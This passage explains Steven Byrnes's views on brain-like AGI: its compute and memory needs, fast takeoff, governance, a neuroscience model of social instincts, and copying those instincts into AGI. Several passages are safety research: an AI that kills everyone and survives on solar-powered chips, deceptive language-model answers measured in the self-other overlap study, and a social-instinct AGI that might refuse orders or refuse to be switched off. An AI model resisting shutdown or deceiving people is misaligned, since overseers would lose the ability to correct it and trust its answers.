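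Engineers wouldn't need the strict version to be true. If the human cortex contains some inborn knowledge of space or objects, an AI could probably learn the same things from experience, though training would take longer. Byrnes adds that children sometimes recover fully from serious brain damage, so much of the cortex's detailed structure may be unnecessary for intelligence.

It is much less certain that a few people could find the algorithm quickly. One of Byrnes's reasons for concluding that it must be simple is that it fits in the genome, but the genome's 750 megabytes could hold millions of lines of computer code. He also expects engineers to look up the settings of the 180 areas in the neuroscience literature instead of working them out again. The literature describes where the areas are and what they connect to, but contains much less about how each one learns. If those details matter,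 a small group could understand the basic algorithm and still need years of experiments to make it work.

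## How much computing power brain-like AGI would need, and what would follow

How long those experiments took would depend partly on how much computing power each one needed, which Byrnes thinks would be very little. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a brain-like AGI at human speed. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that such a card could also train one from scratch. When he first published an estimate, in January 2023, the median guess of 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus was about 3,000 times higher than his, even though their guesses were for an easier version of human-level AI.

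### Counting the brain's operations

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, which pass through connections called synapses. Byrnes's calculation, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), begins with how often this happens:

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ events per second

Byrnes then has to decide how many operations, meaning single steps such as an addition or a multiplication, a computer would need to do the work of one event. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and allowed between 1 and 100. Byrnes uses 1, which gives at most 10¹⁴ operations per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card when he wrote, can do 8.3 × 10¹³.

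Byrnes argues that one operation can be enough to stand in for the complicated chemistry of a synapse, because engineers would copy the brain's method of learning rather than its cells. A laptop takes far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than to multiply them directly. The Super Nintendo games console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz, and one programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a computer running a thousand times faster. Less exact imitations had played the same games well on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

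Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's learning up to that age would take:

10¹⁴ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, or 200 times 10²³. It estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5,000 times 10²³, and cost $490 million to train. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* priced 3 × 10²³ operations at about $200,000 in 2025. At that rate, 10²³ operations would cost about $70,000.

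A single gaming card would still take about 38 years to perform 10²³ operations, which is longer than a child takes to grow up. Byrnes expects developers to use about ten data-center chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations per second would need nearly four months. To finish in two weeks, the AI would have to learn what it needed with about an eighth of the operations in a human lifetime. Byrnes expects savings of this kind because people spend much of their lives on things an AI could skip, but his two-week figure is a second guess that builds on the first.

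### How much a brain remembers

A fast chip is no use if it can't hold what the AI has learned. Byrnes estimates human memory by comparing it with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and that it contains 100 times more vocabulary, gossip, insect lore and the like than any one person knows. That leaves about 1 gigabyte for the person. He thinks knowledge of this sort takes up about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold:

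100 gigabytes ÷ 100 × 10 = 10 gigabytes, or roughly 10¹¹ bits

As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about the same amount.

A hundred billion bits is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes finds this plausible because synapses also do calculations, so storing one fact may take many of them. In the visual cortex, for example, each small patch has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas a program can store the method once and use it everywhere.

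One reader, a computer engineer, replied that this saves less than it seems to, because chips that work in parallel each need their own copy of the method in fast memory. He counted 68 trillion connections at one byte each, and concluded that running one human-level mind would take about 960 data-center cards and perhaps $50 million of equipment. He added that large AI companies could easily afford this, but that it is far more hardware than a gaming computer has.

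Another reader reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, who reportedly knew about 9,000 books nearly word for word. In June 2024 Byrnes raised his upper limit from 10 gigabytes to 100. He said the change made little difference to his conclusions, but an AGI at the new limit would no longer fit on one gaming card. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it would need five. The card can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could go through 10 gigabytes of knowledge 100 times a second, but 100 gigabytes only 10 times. Byrnes's best answer is that a brain doesn't consult everything it knows for every thought. For example, people often don't notice that a painting resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing.

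He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming computer from 2023 could run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He was assuming that people had already spent about three years refining the algorithm, so his estimate is of little use for predicting how much computing power the first working version would need.

### How far the answer could move

Carlsmith thinks anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second could plausibly be enough to match the brain. He considers 10¹⁵ more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. Over 30 years, his range leads to very different totals:

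| Operations per second | Total over 30 years | Compared with training Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³, the low end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10²² | 50,000 times less |
| 10¹⁴, Byrnes's figure | 10²³ | 5,000 times less |
| 10¹⁵, more likely than not enough | 10²⁴ | 500 times less |
| 10¹⁷, the high end of the plausible range | 10²⁶ | 5 times less |
| 10²¹, which Carlsmith thinks is probably more than enough | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times more |

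David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, has argued for about 1,000 operations per synapse per second, which falls in the fourth row. Carlsmith estimated only the computing power needed to run a brain-like system with the right software. He left out limits on memory and warned that the right software might be very hard to create.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on both graphics chips and neural networks, accepts the figure of 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second but argues that a graphics card can't process them efficiently. Most synapses are inactive at any moment, and graphics cards are fastest when they multiply full tables of numbers, so most of their operations would be multiplications by zero. They can also do arithmetic about a thousand times faster than they can fetch data from memory. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023), he estimates that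 training would take the equivalent of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. His earlier essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023), puts the requirement at roughly the scale of GPT-4.

Byrnes replies that GPT-3 appears to do more useful thinking per operation than the brain's language areas, so the brain's sparse wiring can't be saving much arithmetic. A critic redid his calculation and found the two about equal. Neither calculation is much use, because nobody knows how many of GPT-3's passes correspond to one human thought. But the objection about fetching data from memory doesn't depend on that comparison. Byrnes conceded in 2024 that it might be a serious constraint, though he expects clever programmers to find ways around it.

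Cannell also thinks the brain is close to the best possible compromise between speed, size and energy. He argues that evolution arrived at similar solutions in several separate lines of animals and that AI researchers have since rediscovered them, so a much more efficient method probably doesn't exist. Readers replied that someone could still build a far larger machine, and one imagined an artificial brain the size of a factory. That is a good reply to the question of whether AI can surpass people, but it doesn't support Byrnes's worry, which is about groups that could never afford a factory.

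Even if Cannell's range is right, the technology wouldn't be limited to a few very large organizations. At $70,000 per 10²³ operations, the computing he estimates would cost between $700,000 and $70 million.

All these totals cover one successful run. Another reader asked why the estimate should count only a human lifetime of learning, when the brain that does the learning took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. The reply was that evolution is a very wasteful search, so researchers should need much less computing, but that both possibilities deserve some weight. Byrnes has a stronger reason to count only a lifetime, because he thinks the cortex starts out empty and evolution supplied only a learning rule and some settings. Researchers would still have to find those settings. If that took a thousand full-length attempts at $70,000 each, the total would be $70 million, which is affordable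 for Flourish or Astera but not for a hobbyist. Once the settings were known, anyone could repeat the successful run for $70,000.

### From irrelevant to superintelligent

Byrnes's claim about speed is more radical than his claim about computing power. He thinks that once brain-like AI does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research (30 would be fifteen people working for two years). By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, puts the same transition at millions of person-years. He expects the transition to take 0 to 2 years, and he doesn't rule out that a single training run could turn a system nobody cares about into a superintelligence.

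His main reason is that he believes intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the cortex has and language models lack. He also expects brain-like AI to work everything out for itself instead of learning by imitation, as AlphaZero did with Go, and to look unimpressive for most of that time. Nobody will pay much attention to a new method until it does something language models can't. Byrnes thinks any missing piece that would keep brain-like AI from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from reaching that earlier point.

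Once a system passes the test, he sees many easy ways to improve it. Developers could add more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or copy it and let the copies share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 papers on the details of how the brain works.

None of this requires an AI that improves its own code. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the pace of AI progress in 2014 with a simple formula:

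rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

People who expect language models to take off quickly usually think that progress will keep getting harder but AI researchers will increase their effort even faster. Byrnes expects progress to become much easier once someone finds the right method, so a handful of people could advance rapidly with ordinary effort. Yudkowsky has emphasized AI that redesigns itself more than Byrnes does. Byrnes thinks an AI able to do that well would already have the general ability that makes it dangerous, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short period.

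### The case for a slower rise

Paul Christiano has long argued that powerful AI will arrive gradually, because someone nearly always builds a poor version of a valuable technology before anyone builds a good one. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In this scenario, people would have lived with powerful, imperfect AI for some time before superintelligence. He also argues that developers would use AI's advantages in speed, scale and copying before their systems matched the human brain, to make up for whatever those systems still did badly.

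Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. He answers the second objection by arguing that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle let brain-like AI do impressive things but kept it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, suggested in the comments that the first version that works might need 1,000 times more computing power than the brain, and that closing that gap would take time. In that case, developers with large clusters would have useful brain-like AI more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes had already argued that people would make the algorithm efficient early on, while it was still obscure, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run. That is a reason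 to expect some early efficiency gains, but it doesn't show that researchers would find all of them before the system became useful. Byrnes wrote in his 2023 essay that his estimate was most likely to be badly wrong because researchers might miss one of the brain's tricks for saving computation and make up for it with scale.

Greenblatt also pointed out that programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill at chess and Go. He estimated that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best. If brain-like AI followed the same pattern, and 10²³ operations produced a skilled adult, a superintelligence would need between 3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The higher figure is slightly more than it took to train GPT-4.

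Another objection was that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of improvements that each helped when it was added. If there are twenty, researchers might find eight, build something like a slow or very expensive human, and take years to find the other twelve. One reader replied that inventors developed steam engines from simpler engines that all worked, but someone who copied a modern one part by part might have nothing that ran until the last part was in place. Byrnes replied that a system with only some of the parts wouldn't do anything that language models can't, so it would still count as irrelevant.

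That reply makes his claim easier to defend but less informative. If "relevant" means better than the best language model, then every improvement in language models shortens the distance between relevance and superintelligence, whatever happens in brain research. The new method would also arrive in a world already full of capable AI, which Greenblatt noted is very different from a brain in a box in a basement. He considered an extreme version of Byrnes's view, in which a small team with fewer than 32 data-center chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of all the larger groups, and gave it about a 3% chance. He gave about a 10% chance to a sudden jump, before AI can fully automate AI research, worth at least two years of ordinary progress.

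Neither side has evidence about brain-like AI itself, since nobody has built any. The history of technology favors Christiano and Greenblatt. Byrnes's case is unusual because engineers would be copying something that already works, but he hasn't shown that the last missing piece would matter most.

### If Byrnes is right on both counts

Governments that want to control AGI usually think first of large data centers, because they are expensive and hard to hide. The European Union's AI Act, for example, singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a hundred times Byrnes's estimate of the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. The monthly capacity given in Lee (2025), *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, works out to about 4,000 of these lifetimes. But Byrnes thinks that soon after the method became known, tens of thousands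 of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. If he is right, inspectors could know about every large data center and still miss nearly all of these groups.

Byrnes doubts that large, responsible companies would protect everyone, even though their AGIs would still be more powerful than those of small, careless groups. He points out that today's clever people and powerful institutions haven't managed to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He also complains that campaigns to slow AI concentrate on language models, so researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can present themselves as allies. Many of these researchers sincerely describe their work as safer or more controllable.

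Safety research would have to be finished or nearly finished while brain-like AI still looked like a curiosity. Companies might not get the chance to sell weak versions first and learn from their failures. A group with a long lead could slow down to run tests, but only if it kept the algorithm secret, and Byrnes expects that to gain months at best.

Many safety researchers hope that AI will help them solve alignment, but Byrnes thinks brain-like AI would come too late for this. By the time it could do useful alignment research, inventing superintelligence would need only a little more tinkering, while alignment would still need new ideas. An AI that didn't care about the result might also give plausible but wrong answers. Tests of its abilities would go out of date quickly, because a system that keeps learning can fail a test one day and work out the answer the next. Byrnes welcomes help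 from language models but expects it to be modest. Anthropic's figures for Claude already give reason to doubt that expectation.

The amount of computing power an AI needs also affects whether it could do without people. An AI that killed everyone would lose its power stations and chip factories, which might give it good reason not to. Byrnes imagines it getting by with a few solar-powered chips and a robot that builds more robots from scrap. Epoch AI's figures imply that the equivalent of 12 to 16 million of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips were running at the end of 2025. If each did 10¹⁵ operations per second, they could run 120 to 160 million minds on Byrnes's estimate. If memory is the limit, as Cannell's figures suggest, one mind might need about 100 chips, and the total would be 120,000 to 160,000. One reader doubted Byrnes's scenario in either case, because robots and solar panels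 depend on long supply chains and would break down within months without them.

### If he is right only about computing power

Suppose training a human-level AI eventually takes only 10²³ operations, but getting there takes many years of gradual work. Watching data centers would then be useful for a while. If the first version needed 1,000 times as many operations, its training would take 10²⁶. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would have passed that mark by the start of 2027, few enough for a government to track. As the method became more efficient, training would become too small to detect this way. Regulators would end up with the same problem, but they would have some warning and time to prepare.

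Researchers could also study weak brain-like systems for years before strong ones existed. Starting early would still be sensible, but researchers wouldn't have to get everything right before the method attracted attention. AI help would also come in time to be useful, though people would still need a way to tell whether they could trust it.

A gradual rise wouldn't make development any easier to stop. If the leading companies discovered something alarming and agreed to pause, any group with the latest algorithm and a few hundred thousand dollars could continue.

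## How human social instincts might work in the brain

Cheap computing power would let many groups train a brain-like AGI, but they would still need to know what to reward. Byrnes hopes to find part of the answer in the innate drives that make people care about one another. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post of his series, describes a project to reverse-engineer these drives. Ideally, the result would be a short outline of a program that fits everyday behavior, makes sense as a product of evolution and could run on real neurons.

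His main attempt at such an outline is *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He developed it in two November 2025 posts, *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2*. In May 2026, he released a third version of the 2024 sketch as a preprint from the Astera Institute.

### What the genes can't know

Suppose Jun tells a man that Xiu thinks he is cute. The news should please him, and some pattern of activity in his cortex now represents it. In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem has to produce the pleasure, but it has no inborn way to recognize that pattern.

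The genes determine roughly which parts of the cortex handle sound and which handle sight, but that is too coarse to explain why the man cared when Jun named Xiu. If Jun had named Fang instead, the same kinds of information would have reached the same regions, and the man might not have cared. Researchers call this the symbol grounding problem. An inborn detector for smiling faces wouldn't solve it, because people also care about friends who are out of sight.

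### From a slumped friend to a new desire

Suppose Maya is daydreaming in a café when her friend Ben walks in. He has just lost his job, and his shoulders are slumped. Byrnes's proposal would explain what happens next in four steps.

First, crude detectors in Maya's brainstem respond to a human face and a human walk, as they would if Ben were a stranger. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is another member of the same species). They also turn her eyes and attention towards Ben, which ends the daydream. If the daydream continued, her brain might learn to connect its reaction to Ben with whatever she was daydreaming about.

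Second, thought assessors, the learned circuits that predict signals in the steering subsystem, learn which patterns in her cortex tend to accompany the flag. After that, the flag can come on even when she is only thinking about Ben.

The third step, a brief shared feeling, depends on things Maya learned years ago. Her cortex grouped her bodily sensations into concepts such as displeasure and learned that displeasure goes with slumped shoulders. One of her assessors learned that when the displeasure concept is active, her steering subsystem is usually signaling displeasure. That assessor learned only while she was paying attention to her own body.

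When the flag comes on, it briefly draws Maya's attention away from her body. Her concept of displeasure no longer has to match how she feels, so the sight of Ben can activate it, and the assessor then predicts displeasure. Because the flag is on, her steering subsystem treats this prediction as information about Ben. The assessor also stops learning for that moment. Otherwise, it would learn from Maya's own comfort that the prediction was wrong, and would gradually stop responding to other people's unhappiness.

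The exchange takes a fraction of a second, and Maya doesn't have to imagine Ben's situation in detail. Byrnes thinks other assessors work differently. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, for example, one assessor learns that seeing Zoe is stressful for her employee, while another picks up whether Zoe herself seems stressed. The steering subsystem needs both kinds of information and has to keep them separate.

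In the fourth step, the steering subsystem turns Ben's apparent feeling into a reward. It has a setting that runs from enemy to friend, and it takes account of how alert the encounter makes Maya, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes draws this as a circuit, but in simplified form it is a multiplication:

reward = stakes × friend or enemy × how pleased the other person seems

Suppose the stakes are 0.5, Ben counts as a friend at 0.8, and he seems displeased at −0.6. Maya gets a reward of 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.24, so seeing him is unpleasant. She listens to him, and his mood rises to 0.2, which gives her a reward of 0.08. If her critic corrects half its error each time, the thought of comforting Ben rises in value from 0 to 0.04, while the thought of him being miserable falls to −0.12. With enough such experiences, she will want his happiness for its own sake. If Ben were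 an enemy at −0.8, his displeasure would have given her a reward of +0.24, and she would have learned to enjoy his troubles. Byrnes therefore calls this the compassion/spite circuit.

A reward like this depends on what Maya is thinking, which makes it non-behaviorist in Byrnes's sense. Byrnes gives the example of someone who realizes that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment. The reward comes when the person understands the remark, although nothing has happened outside their head.

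Some readers of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* doubted that the learning could be selective enough. One argued that a spider landing on an exercise bike doesn't make people afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that it probably does, very slightly, and that the fear fades after a few harmless encounters with exercise bikes. Another reader suggested that evolution could have given people direct responses to facial expressions, which would make the shared feeling unnecessary. Byrnes thought this unlikely to be the main explanation, since blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

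### Why people want to be liked

Wanting someone to be happy is different from wanting them to think well of you. Byrnes at first assumed the second desire needed its own drive, but he now thinks the same circuit produces both desires.

His argument depends on when the circuit is most active. Eye contact triggers it strongly, and so does someone walking up and saying "hey". At those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. The reward therefore tends to arrive when someone is pleased while thinking about you, and you learn to want exactly that. Depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about you, Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

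| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to be pleased with you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: you enjoy their suffering | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes attributes a great deal of human life to approval reward, including the wish for credit, the fear of blame and much of people's respect for social norms. The reward is strongest when the approval comes from people who seem important. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore the customs of forty-year-olds. Because thoughts alone can trigger the reward, people can also get a little of it by imagining how they look to someone they admire. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, and that the resulting feeling is what we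 call pride. Approval reward would also explain why a person might feel uneasy about breaking a rule even when nobody could find out. The situation resembles earlier ones in which someone did find out, and knowing that nobody will this time doesn't make the unease vanish.

Sympathy reward can also lead people to ignore suffering, because looking away from a suffering friend stops the unpleasant feeling, just as helping does. People can also stop the feeling by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant, not quite a person, or actually fine. Byrnes asks why, then, anyone ever pays attention to a friend's pain. Part of his answer is approval reward, since people like to think of themselves as compassionate.

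Sympathy and the wish for approval often differ in strength in the same person, which is hard to explain if one circuit produces both. Byrnes answers that what a person learns depends on when the circuit fires. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely reacts to a stranger across the room will mostly learn to want approval. He thinks many autistic people show the reverse pattern, because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. He attributes one kind of sociopathy to unusually low physiological arousal, which would reduce the "stakes" term and weaken all four rewards without weakening hunger.

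These explanations are ingenious but easy to produce. One reader reported almost no guilt or concern for others, along with a very strong need to be liked, and asked Byrnes about it. Byrnes, who said he was speculating, suggested that the reader might have the feelings without noticing them, or might have learned long ago to avoid them because they hurt too much. Either could be true, but if the theory can explain any mixture of traits, observing people's personalities won't do much to test it.

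Another reader argued that approval reward could keep people punishing rule-breakers once the custom existed, but couldn't start the custom. If nobody had ever punished dishonesty, punishing a liar wouldn't win approval. Byrnes agreed that something else was needed and proposed an earlier stage, in which people get angry over ordinary conflicts, such as two sisters wanting different dinners. From many such quarrels, everyone learns that people get angry about things they think are bad. After that, getting angry at a liar is a way to show that you value honesty.

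### What researchers have found in mice

The best support for Byrnes's general approach comes from experiments on rodents, in which researchers can switch small groups of neurons on and off. Many of these experiments use optogenetics, which genetically alters neurons so that light activates or silences them.

In 2011 Dayu Lin, working in David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech, activated cells in a small part of the hypothalamus of male mice called the ventrolateral ventromedial nucleus. The mice immediately attacked whatever was in front of them, including females and an inflated rubber glove. Silencing the cells reduced normal fighting. In 2014 Anderson's group found that stimulating a particular type of cell there weakly produced sniffing and mounting, while stimulating it more strongly produced attacks.

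Lin's own laboratory at New York University later showed that the region also affects what mice want. The researchers taught male mice to poke their noses into a port for access to a weaker male they could attack. The mice did this less when the researchers quieted the region. Poking a port is not an inborn reflex, so the region had to be influencing a learned action, as a drive must in Byrnes's model.

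Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard found something similar for parenting. Virgin male mice usually attack pups. In 2014 the researchers activated cells that produce the signaling molecule galanin in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. The males stopped attacking and groomed the pups. Killing these cells made both males and females much worse parents. In 2018 the group showed that different subsets of the cells control different parts of parenting. When the researchers stimulated the cells' fibers leading to a region rich in dopamine neurons, mice climbed over a barrier to reach pups more often but didn't care for them any more than before.

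Byrnes guesses that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of cells that inhibit each other, like the groups that control hunger and fullness. He says nobody has found them, but in 2023 Lin's laboratory described a similar pair in female mice. Cells in the medial preoptic area promote care for pups, and cells in a neighboring structure, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, drive females to kill pups. Each group inhibits the other, and the balance shifts towards care when a female becomes a mother. These cells control only behavior towards pups, so they can't be the general friend-or-enemy setting, but they show that the brain uses this kind of arrangement for social behavior.

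In 2025 Ding Liu, Dulac and colleagues reported two groups of cells that seem to control the need for company. One is active while a mouse is alone, and the other becomes active when it rejoins its companions. Mice that could see, hear and smell their companions through a perforated divider, but not touch them, still behaved as if they were isolated. Isolated mice also preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one. The brain evidently detects company partly by a crude sign, gentle touch, much as Byrnes's inborn detectors would. But he thinks loneliness has its own circuit, so this isn't evidence for the compassion/spite circuit in particular.

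Two papers in *Science* in February 2025 described a behavior closer to compassion, in which mice help an unconscious companion. In one, from Li Zhang's group at the University of Southern California, mice spent about 47% of a 13-minute test interacting with the companion. They licked its face and often pulled its tongue out, which opened its airway. When the researchers put a plastic ball in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the helper removed it about 80% of the time. The mice did more for companions they knew, and the behavior depended partly on hypothalamic cells that release the hormone oxytocin.

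Rats also help selectively. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found in 2011 that 23 of 30 rats learned to open a container with another rat trapped inside, compared with 5 of 40 when the container held no rat. In 2014 they reported that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of an unfamiliar one. Rats learn which strains to help from the rats they live with, since those raised from birth with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own.

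These experiments establish that small, inborn groups of cells control a good deal of social behavior, and that some of them influence motivation as well as reflexes. They don't show that rodents briefly share one another's feelings in the way Byrnes describes. He says that a rat might help because a happy squeak is rewarding to hear, which would require no shared feeling. He also knows of no good evidence that rats make flexible plans to hurt rats they hate, so rodents may have only the compassionate half of the circuit. Researchers can't run most of these experiments on people.

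### Does empathy come free?

Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) offers a simpler explanation. A brain can't experience every situation, so it has to guess how good a new one will be from its similarity to old ones. The cortex presumably uses many of the same neurons to represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain", because learning every concept twice would be wasteful. The brain's estimate of reward for one therefore carries over to the other, so another person's pain feels bad. This basic empathy didn't have to evolve separately, though evolution can strengthen or suppress it.

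Millidge's account predicts that people will empathize most with those who resemble them, and he cites research showing that people feel more for species that are closer to us in evolution. It also predicts that nearly all mammals will have some empathy, and he mentions rats that stop pressing a lever for food when it shocks another rat. He also describes a study that measured the brain activity of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents. Both groups first responded to the pain of people on either side, and then the response to the other side faded. This looks like automatic empathy that the brain then suppresses. But in Byrnes's sketch the shared feeling also comes before the friend-or-enemy setting takes effect, so the result doesn't clearly favor either account.

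Byrnes accepts that the representations overlap, but argues in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the spillover wouldn't last. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta, because both are white and come in blocks, but one bite of feta corrects the mistake. Similarly, a child who likes chocolate might at first expect some pleasure from watching Ahmed eat it. If she expects a reward of 5 and gets nothing, and her brain corrects half the error each time, the expectation falls to 2.5, then 1.25, and after ten occasions it is below 0.005. Since adults do feel for other people, Byrnes concludes that some evolved mechanism must protect the feeling from being unlearned. In his own sketch, the assessor stops learning while the flag is on, which prevents this unlearning.

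In the comments on his post, Millidge replied that people often do lose empathy through repetition. When they don't, he suggested, some other part of the brain might check whether the person in pain is a friend or an enemy and turn the signal into a reward accordingly. Byrnes asked how that part of the brain would tell the difference. They disagree much less than the titles of their posts suggest, since both think that shared representations provide the raw material and that something else has to turn it into lasting motives. Byrnes has tried to specify what else is needed, which makes his account more useful to an engineer and easier to prove wrong.

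One reader of Byrnes's reply suggested that no extra mechanism was needed if being kind nearly always benefited the kind person. Children depend on other people, so they would learn that others' happiness predicts their own, and they would keep that lesson as adults. Byrnes answered that people readily drop childhood habits when their circumstances change. He didn't drive as a child, when it was illegal and dangerous, but started without hesitation once he was old enough. The reader replied that adults still benefit from being kind, which is often true but doesn't explain why people are kind when they expect to gain nothing.

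People who think empathy is automatic often appeal to mirror neurons. In the early 1990s researchers in Parma found neurons in macaques that fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it watched someone else do so. In 2019 a group in Amsterdam found neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of rats that responded both when a rat was in pain and when it saw another rat receive a shock. Rats were less likely to freeze at the sight when the researchers temporarily shut the region down. Millidge regards mirror neurons as an ordinary by-product of learning a concept such as "grasping" that applies to anyone. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* similarly proposes that people represent others' emotions in the circuits that read their own.

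Byrnes considers many claims about mirror neurons doubtful, but his main point is that sharing a representation doesn't determine how someone feels about it. For example, a reader of his post said that when he wins a close strategy game at the last minute, he vividly imagines his opponent's dismay, and it makes him chuckle.

Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio tried to create the overlap on purpose, using a method they published in 2024 called self-other overlap training. They gave language models pairs of prompts that were alike except that one was about the model and the other was about someone else, and trained the models to process the two more similarly. In the main test, a burglar asks which room to search for something valuable, and an answer counts as deceptive if it sends him to the wrong room. A model with 27 billion parameters gave a deceptive answer every time before the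 training and 9.3% of the time afterwards.

The change in behavior is large, but it is weak evidence for automatic empathy. The researchers had to force the overlap, and they didn't then let the model learn from rewards that favor telling self and other apart. Byrnes expects the overlap to stop mattering after that kind of learning. The model could also pass the test by giving the burglar the answer it would use itself, without caring what happened to anyone.

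### How someone could test the sketch

Byrnes is most confident about the inborn detectors and the learned predictors, fairly confident about the shared feeling, and least confident about the specific circuits for compassion and approval, which he calls speculative and "oversimplified at best". This ranking seems right, because researchers have studied inborn reactions to other animals for decades and know that brains learn to predict them, but nobody has found the flag or shown that it stops an assessor from learning.

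A reader of *Social drives 1* proposed several psychology experiments, such as recording activity in the cheek and brow muscles while people think about a rival's good and bad qualities in quick succession. Byrnes doubted that such experiments were worth the time because he could easily explain any result, and he said he almost never has two plausible theories to compare. His reply fairly reflects how hard the subject is, but being able to explain any result is also a serious weakness in a theory. Millidge does offer a rival theory of why empathy lasts.

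Byrnes's preferred experiment would look for the flag directly. Researchers would first find one of the inborn detectors, such as the one for faces, and trace where its neurons send their signals. They would then study those targets one at a time. His best guess is that the flag is among the small cell groups of the medial preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus where Dulac's group found the cells for parenting. If he is right, one group of cells should respond to another animal whether the mouse sees, hears or smells it, and also when the mouse is alone but has learned to expect company.

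Finding such cells would support the first two steps but leave open whether the brain shares feelings as Byrnes proposes. To test this, researchers would need to record from an assessor for pain or pleasure while one mouse watches another. If he is right, the assessor should respond to the other mouse's pain, and its connections should stay the same even though the watching mouse isn't hurt. If the connections weakened a little each time, as they do when an expected reward fails to arrive, his explanation of lasting compassion would be wrong.

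A complete wiring map of a mouse brain would narrow the search, and Byrnes believes one is possible within years. He thinks that with enough money, researchers could even map a human brain before anyone builds AGI. A map would show which cells connect the detectors to the brain's reward signals, but researchers would still need to study living animals to find out what those cells do.

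## Whether copying human social instincts would make AGI trustworthy

Byrnes has spent years working towards finding those cells and understanding compassion and the wish for approval well enough to write both drives as code. Even if neuroscientists managed this, he doesn't think engineers could simply install the code and trust the result.

### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of his series, Byrnes describes two ways to make a brain-like AGI safe. One is to build a *controlled AGI*, whose makers decide what it should want, such as to do whatever its owner asks, or to design a better solar cell without causing a disaster. They give it that goal using the reward function and whatever tools they have for inspecting its thoughts, and they trust it because they know what its goal is.

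The makers of a *social-instinct AGI* give it an edited set of human social drives and suitable experience, and let it form its own goals. They trust it because they know what kind of process produced those goals. If this approach worked, the AGI would help people because it cared about them. It might also refuse an order it thought was cruel, or refuse to let anyone switch it off.

Byrnes wants researchers to pursue both human-like social instincts and controlled AGI, because nobody knows whether either approach would work. Engineers could combine them, for example by adding some compassion to an AGI with a narrow task in case it did something unexpected. Byrnes is more hopeful about social instincts because nature contains no example of a controlled AGI.

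### The case for copying

Humans are the only generally intelligent beings we know of, and many of them care about others. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that if humans can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too. If humans can't, we are in trouble whatever anyone builds. This is reasonable, but most of the difficulty is in determining how human-like an AGI would need to be.

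Engineers could also leave out the worst human drives. For example, they could fix the AGI's friend-or-enemy setting at "friend", so it would never enjoy anyone's suffering. Byrnes doesn't think the AGI would need spite to stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims would be reason enough.

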